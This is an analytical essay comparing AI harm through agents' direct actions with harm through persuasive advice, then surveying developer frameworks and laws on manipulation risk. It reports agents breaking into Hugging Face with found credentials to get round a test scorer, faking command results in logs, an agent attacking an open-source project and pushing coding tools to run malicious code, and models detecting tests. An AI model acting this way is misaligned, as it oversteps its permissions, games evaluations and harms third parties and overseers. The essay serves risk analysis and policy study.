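| | Direct action | Talk alone |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes or hours | As fast as people act, usually days or months |
| Human veto | Only where a person controls access or is watching | At every step, if the person uses it |
| Precision | The computer runs the exact command | The person may change the advice or follow half of it |
| Feedback on results | Immediate | Only what users choose to report |
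| Persistence | Until someone removes the access and repairs the damage | Opinions mostly drift back, but completed decisions may stand |
| Traces left | Logs of commands, which an agent may try to alter | A transcript, usually with no record of what the person did next |
| People needed | None, unless a person guards something | At least one |
| Is one success enough? | Often, for a serious breach | Only if that person controls something important |

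The Hugging Face agents went from reading private files to running their own code in about eleven hours. In the humanities grants case, about three weeks passed between the DOGE officials' arrival and the terminations, even though the officials were in a hurry. Slower action gives others more time to object. Talk can still have fast effects when listeners act quickly. A user can run a script in seconds, and a false warning about a bank can lead customers to empty their accounts in a day.

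Tools also let an agent learn from each attempt. An agent could see immediately whether a Hugging Face server had returned a file, and it could post anything useful for hundreds of other agents to copy. Even with immediate feedback, the agents sometimes reached the wrong conclusion. They spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI had never built, when they could have passed by submitting the flags they had already calculated.

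An AI system that carries out an action exactly as intended can still choose the wrong target. AISI's agent seems to have attacked the open-source project because it mistakenly thought the project was connected to its test.

Direct action can leave very detailed evidence. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. From these, the company inferred that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions. But Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that most of them mainly wanted to understand the scorer. So a nearly complete log of an agent's actions may still leave its purpose in doubt. The log may also be false in places, since at least 7% of the transcripts contained command results that the agents had faked, apparently as small tests.

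With talk, the hard part is connecting a transcript to a decision. In the humanities case that took a court order.

Direct action and influence through talk also require different cleanup. Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. An organisation can't remove an opinion that a chatbot has given its staff, so it can only tell them that the advice was unsound and reopen any resulting decisions that can still be reversed.

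### When the person stops being a check

The line between influence through talk and direct action depends on what the person does. Kenton and colleagues call it fuzzy because somebody could connect a language agent's text to machinery that acts on it. A person who carries out whatever she reads connects the text to action in the same way.

Suppose a harmful plan needs n separate steps from people, and each is carried out with probability q. The plan succeeds with probability

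qⁿ

With five steps, that is about 3% if q is 0.5, but 59% if q is 0.9. If q is 1, the people only add a delay. Reliance is therefore a rough measure of how close a chat-only deployment is to direct action.

A long script also reduces the number of human steps. Suppose an office manager asks a chatbot for a script to tidy up the company's shared files, then runs it without reading it. The script may contain 200 commands, but she has made only one decision. If it fails and she pastes the error message into the chat, the chatbot also gets feedback. She can still stop, and the script can do only what her account is allowed to do. But those limits help only if she notices a problem in time or her account has few permissions.

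Where she runs the code also matters. In the AISI case, a suspicious member of the public opened the malicious code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to it. On an ordinary work computer, the same code could have accessed anything the user could. AISI also found that the agent had tried to persuade people's AI coding tools to run malicious code. If one of those tools runs instructions without asking, text can cause direct action with no person in between.

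An office can remove its own checks in a similar way. The council's six grants officers have 600 chances to object if they read 600 applications before looking at the assistant's recommendations. If one of them instead copies a column of 600 recommendations into the payment system, she has one chance to object and probably won't use it. DOGE came close to this with the explanations it took from ChatGPT. A council that worked this way would gain little by refusing to give the assistant a login, apart from the time before the payments go out.

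A system can also persuade a person to give it access, as in the AI-box games. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) assumes that a perfectly sealed oracle values release above everything else, and that at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead someone to release it. One proposed remedy is to let the oracle choose only from a short list of answers believed to be safe. The council could limit its assistant to "approve", "reject" and "refer to a colleague". The assistant could not then write a malicious script or argue for a login, but its choices could still favour some applicants, and officers would lose its explanations.

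Attackers with tools may not need to persuade anyone. The Hugging Face agents used credentials they had found online. When one of them considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, it asked the other agents for consent, and one vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). The first agent complied, but the break-in continued. AISI's agent, by contrast, was willing to write to strangers. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a model that breaks or respects one rule will treat other rules the same way.

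### How much coherence each route requires

The Hugging Face agents did a good deal of damage with only the narrow aim of passing a test. An AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 showed interest in the scorer, though Wijk and colleagues didn't check those labels closely. Many had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but went ahead because "task impossible, peers doing it". None of them tried to alert a human.

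Nothing in this required a plan to gain power over months. With tools, a model that usually behaves well can cause serious trouble in one bad episode. Suppose a model pursues some unwanted aim in one episode out of ten, close to the 8% of AISI's runs that included unsanctioned actions. Over 20 episodes, the chance of at least one bad one is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Now suppose the model can only talk, and the same harm requires five officials to receive advice that serves the same aim, each in a separate conversation. If each conversation has a one-in-ten chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is

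0.1⁵ = 0.00001

That is a chance of one in 100,000 per attempt, or about one in 5,000 over 20 attempts. If the model pursued the aim in nine conversations out of ten, the chance per attempt would be 59%. Occasional misbehaviour is therefore dangerous in a model with tools, but a plan that depends on several conversations will rarely work unless the model pursues its aim consistently.

The calculation assumes the conversations are independent, but a shared bias could push all five officials the same way even if the AI has no goal, as in the invented election. A shared bias isn't enough if the harm depends on giving the officials different advice. If a single central banker can do the harm alone, causing it through talk requires no more coherence than causing it directly.

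The Hugging Face agents had advantages in coordinating that separate chats usually lack. OpenAI had given them the same kind of task, some ran for days, and they could use the message board as a shared memory. One agent passed its notes to a successor that had the same task and a larger budget. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. Copies of a chatbot start with different questions from different people, so they have no common task unless training has given them one.

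However, copies can arrive at the same behaviour without sharing a memory. OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, before these runs began. The first new agent whose transcript the investigators saw started on the evening of 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents had set up another board. They faced the same obstacle, had the same storage system, and found much the same solution. Chatbot users bring more varied problems, but thousands of them may ask almost the same question about a mortgage or faulty code.

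A developer can also make a question-answering system less likely to pursue a goal through its users. Bengio and colleagues point out that a system rewarded for accurate predictions over the long term might benefit from making the world more predictable. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes a way to avoid this incentive. Operators randomly either read an answer and give no reward for it, or reward an answer that nobody reads, so the system never earns a reward by influencing its readers.

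This works for a share-price forecast, because the price can be checked later even if nobody has read the forecast. It works badly for advice on whether to close a factory, because nobody learns how the advice would turn out unless someone follows it. An agent with tools is a harder case still, because its developer usually wants to reward it for the effects of its actions.

### Fewer barriers and later permissions

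The argument for worrying more about talk than direct action is that talk meets fewer technical barriers. A company can block a forbidden command more easily than a bad recommendation that looks like a good one. Even commands are hard to judge by their wording. When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of the attackers' commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish the defenders from the attackers. Slanted advice would be even harder to filter. If a chatbot told a council to delay replacing its software, the words would be the same whether the advice was honest or slanted.

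That leaves people as the main barrier, and the maintainer case is mixed evidence of how reliably they stop an agent. The agent failed against a maintainer and an outsider who were both alert to malicious code. But AISI concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The agent was also a stranger asking for a favour, whereas an assistant that has given an engineer good answers for a year starts with much more trust.

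Influence through talk can also lead to direct action. If the council's officers find that the assistant's advice is nearly always right, they may ask it to file the awards itself to save them typing. This can happen without the assistant seeking it or arguing for it. A chat-only deployment may therefore be temporary, and the assistant's months of good advice are likely to become the main argument for giving it permissions.

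Waiting for those permissions would be hard for a model with a goal of its own. It would have to give good advice in thousands of conversations, usually without remembering the others, and hide the goal in any that someone checks. The council might also replace it with a newer version before granting access, and the new version might not share the goal. This makes deliberate patience less likely than an accident in which a model with a good record as an adviser gets tools and then misbehaves in a situation that never came up in chat. Good advice about grants is weak evidence of what the model will do when a task is impossible and it can cheat, so the council should test the model with tools in an isolated copy of its own systems before connecting it to the real ones.

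## Checking how developers and governments classify risk from conversation

If a council withheld tools from its assistant, several existing rules on severe AI risk would barely apply to it. Developers and lawmakers wrote most of them with weapons, cyberattacks and self-directed systems in mind. To see how each rule treats conversation, suppose a chatbot persuades the central bank official to refuse a failing bank a loan, and the collapse costs several billion pounds. Nobody forced her to refuse. In one version, a hostile group had set up the chatbot to give her that advice, while in the other, the advice came from an unintended bias.

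The rules can cover a harm even when a person carries out the last step. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, calls for strong safeguards on any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use catastrophic chemical or biological weapons. A model could provide that help through text alone. But the weapon maker already wants to do harm and lacks only the knowledge, unlike the official, who wants to protect the banking system and gets bad advice.

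### Google's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety rules in September 2025. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation level if its conversations can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in settings identified as high-stakes and this would reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

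The definition here is about a change in someone's behaviour, so the official's free choice wouldn't exclude her case. But Google lists manipulation under misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model to cause harm. That covers the hostile group. A separate level for "stealth and situational awareness" might apply if the model had misled her for reasons of its own. A model reaches that level when Google can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. An accidental lean fits neither level well, because it involves no threat actor or scheming model.

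Google recommends the same security against theft for a model at the manipulation level as for one that could help with weapons or major cyberattacks. It does not recommend stronger security because manipulation does harm more slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Both arguments are reasonable for an election campaign that lasts months, but they are weaker for a bank run or a decision due by midnight, when nobody has time to organise a defence.

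*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tests whether AI models can manipulate people. The company ran nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a model explicitly instructed to manipulate them, a model without that instruction, or a comparison group without AI. Afterwards, the researchers measured participants' attitudes again and gave them a chance to act on them, for example in a simulated investment.

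They measured efficacy, which is whether the model changes what people think or do, and propensity, which is how often it tries manipulative tactics. The models used these tactics most when told to. The models were least effective on health, where the test concerned a choice of dietary supplements, and success in one field didn't predict success in another. The central bank could therefore learn little about advice on emergency lending from a good result on investments, and would have to test that advice separately. King also cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

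Google also assessed its latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, for manipulation. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the subject in about 15 pages, including a section on testing by outsiders. thezvi, a blogger who reviews such reports, quotes the summary in *Gemini 4 Argon*. It lists three thresholds that Google can't rule out the model approaching without safeguards: cyberattacks, biological weapons and stealth. Manipulation isn't among them, which suggests that Google was less worried about it. thezvi also found that Argon was much more likely than earlier models to notice when it was being tested, which could make its measured propensity to manipulate too low.

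Google decides which contexts count as high-stakes and whether a model has reached the level. The critique *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes several recent changes but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. This is a bigger problem for manipulation than for cyberattacks, because outsiders can at least see whether a cyberattack worked.

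### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each risk from low to critical. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three areas and leaves persuasion out. Persuasion also isn't one of the "research categories", which are areas that OpenAI thinks could pose severe risks but that don't yet meet its criteria for tracking.

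The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists those five criteria. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion is clearly measurable, as the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues show. The last criterion is harder to meet, because most changes of opinion fade within months. But the official's refusal of the loan would be both immediate and irreversible. A developer that judges persuasion by its usual effects will overlook rare conversations like that one, which could have the most serious effects.

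According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would instead rely on its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue rather than a core risk. These measures could catch a lobbying firm that runs a persuasive chatbot, but they would probably miss a bias in the official's ordinary assistant, since she isn't campaigning for anything.

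The main relevant change in 2026 was to OpenAI's Model Spec. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the October version makes human agency one of five core values and says models should help users make their own decisions. OpenAI conceded that its current models don't yet fully follow the new version. In August, the company had also announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives two reasons, both concerning direct action: the attack on Hugging Face and a model close to OpenAI's critical cybersecurity threshold.

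Anthropic has a threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" but none for persuasion. The threshold applies to systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets", and that are capable enough of autonomous action and subterfuge to make later catastrophe much more likely. A chat-only assistant at the central bank could be highly relied on. Whether it had extensive access would depend on whether "access" includes reading confidential papers that the official pastes into the chat. Anthropic's sabotage reports consider slanted advice to governments, so the company evidently regards this kind of influence as relevant. Anthropic also says that a developer might need to show evidence that a model lacks the propensity to manipulate its users.

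xAI is closer to Google. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation as a dual-use capability, meaning one with both good and bad uses, next to cybersecurity and weapons.

A company with a threshold for manipulation risk may still have a model that agrees to manipulate. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* repeated FAR.AI's test of whether models agree to argue for harmful positions. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 now almost never tried on topics that nearly everyone considers harmful, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic tracks persuasion as a separate severe risk. Google does, but its Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its earlier model. Google's threshold is based on how persuasive a model can be, while FAR.AI tests whether a model will try to persuade when asked.

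### What the law counts

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the aim or effect of distorting someone's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The law therefore doesn't treat the person's own decision as breaking the link between the chatbot and the harm. But the ban probably wouldn't cover advice consisting of true and relevant facts that all favour one side, and lawyers could argue about whether a habit learned in training is "purposeful".

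The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. It names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models should assess, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The definition covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". Of all these rules, this one fits the official's case most closely, and it also covers influence over millions of voters. It may not cover a model that leans one way by accident, because the definition specifies "strategic" distortion.

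California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk much more narrowly. A single incident must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of the things the law lists: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carried out a cyberattack or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The bank's collapse would easily cost enough, but bad advice on a loan isn't on the list. A chatbot that swindled people out of their savings might be, since the law counts theft by false pretences, but the losses would have to come from one incident.

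New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 counted harm done by an "intervening human actor" only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor and the person's conduct was foreseeable and preventable. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul then brought the law close to California's, so bad advice on a loan would probably fall outside it as well.

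| Rule | What it requires | Would it cover the official's decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's manipulation level | Misuse that changes behaviour and does severe harm | Yes, if the hostile group was behind the advice |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A tracked capability, which persuasion no longer is | No |
| Anthropic's high-stakes threshold | Heavy reliance, extensive access and a capacity for sabotage | Perhaps, depending on what counts as access |
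| EU code of practice | Strategic distortion aimed at many people or at important decision-makers | Yes for the hostile group, doubtful for an accidental lean |
| EU AI Act's ban | A manipulative or deceptive technique that impairs the decision | Only if the advice worked that way |
| California's SB 53 | A listed kind of conduct and very large harm in one incident | Probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | Probably not |

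Company rules and laws also influence each other. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that developers' frameworks were a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. If most companies stop tracking persuasion, lawmakers will have fewer working tests to copy.

### Whether persuasion needs its own category

The argument for a separate persuasion category is that someone then has to check for that risk. After OpenAI dropped the category, thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that including it had been one of the best things about the original framework. He also argued that a developer who defends only against attacks it can describe in detail is bound to fail. This objection has some force, because the NEH terminations followed a path that few people would have described in advance. But a category also needs something to measure. A company that promised to guard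 against persuasion in general, without naming a decision or a group of users, could not tell whether it had succeeded.

The strongest argument against a risk category for persuasion is that persuasion overlaps with ordinary useful speech. Refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent affects very few users, but making a chatbot less convincing would also make it worse at talking someone out of stopping his heart medication. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan call persuasion a dual-use capability for this reason in *Can AI persuade us?*, and point to evidence that chatbots can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. This is a reason not to block persuasive answers, but a risk category could instead trigger tests and closer monitoring, which burden users much less.

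People also disagree about who is responsible when a human decides. If the official is fully responsible for refusing the loan, her bank's rules may seem the right way to deal with bad advice, and a separate AI category might give officials an excuse to blame the chatbot. The court in the humanities case held officials responsible for answers they had adopted. However, an official can't correct a lean that shows only when somebody compares thousands of conversations. The developer can make that comparison before release, so it makes sense to require it to do so and leave the official responsible for her decision.

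A test of one conversation may also be the wrong test. Suppose an assistant moves people by half a point on a 100-point scale in each conversation, and ratings vary between people by about 25 points. By a standard calculation, the number of people a trial needs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect is about

16 × (25 / effect)²

Detecting an effect of half a point would take 40,000 people per group, several times as many as took part in all nine of Google's studies. But if people talk to the assistant daily and nine-tenths of the accumulated effect remains each day, the total approaches five points. A two-month trial would need only about 400 people per group to detect that, plus some extra to allow for dropouts.

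The trial can use fewer people only if the effects add up. If only half of the effect survived from one day to the next, the total would never exceed one point, and the trial would need 10,000 people per group. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for a popular assistant. Developers have the users and records to find out, but participants would have to consent to months of observation, and researchers would have to avoid pushing them into decisions they later regretted. Google's definition mentions change "over the course of interactions", so a long trial would suit it better than a single session.

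Hinds and colleagues think the main risk may come more from the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content than from how persuasive any one message is. A test on individual people can't measure scale, so a developer would have to combine the result with the number of users and the direction of the advice, as in the election estimate.

### Precautions and their costs

A ban on persuasive uses, such as OpenAI's restrictions on campaigning, is easy to announce and targets people who set out to manipulate others. It also stops a small charity from using a chatbot to argue its case, while a rival with money can hire canvassers. Enforcing the ban means inspecting conversations, which intrudes on privacy and takes computing power. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring after the Hugging Face attack adds about 20% overhead. Slanted advice would be harder for a monitor to spot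 than a break-in.

Developers could also limit the length and speed of replies on sensitive subjects. In the debating trials, this removed the AI's lead over coached experts. But users would get fewer facts, and a short answer can be as one-sided as a long one.

A label telling users that they are talking to an AI takes almost no effort to add, but it does little for someone who opened a chatbot on purpose. Hinds and colleagues report that familiarity with AI doesn't consistently help people recognise its output, and that people who know about AI content may still judge it by how fluent and confident it sounds. Disclosure to the next person who receives the user's work is more useful. If the official marks in her memo which parts of her reasoning came from a chatbot, her deputy knows what to check. Staff may hide their AI use if they expect criticism, so a disclosure rule works best where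 AI use is allowed.

Caps on reliance and memory resets act on the relationship instead of the single answer, but they have the weaknesses that Oberman describes.

An independent second opinion is the most direct protection for a large decision. If a second officer at the council spent half an hour on each of the 600 grant applications, at £30 an hour, the checks would cost £9,000 a year. That is small compared with the £1.35 million that the assistant's advice might redirect. The second officer should read each application and reach her own view before seeing the first officer's decision. For the largest awards, she should do this without AI, because even a different model may lean the same way.

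The same check is harder at a central bank during a crisis, when an hour's delay may do more harm than a mistake. The bank could have its staff write down its conditions for lending before a crisis, while there is time to argue about them. An official who wanted to depart from those conditions on a chatbot's advice would then have to explain why to a colleague who hadn't seen the conversation.
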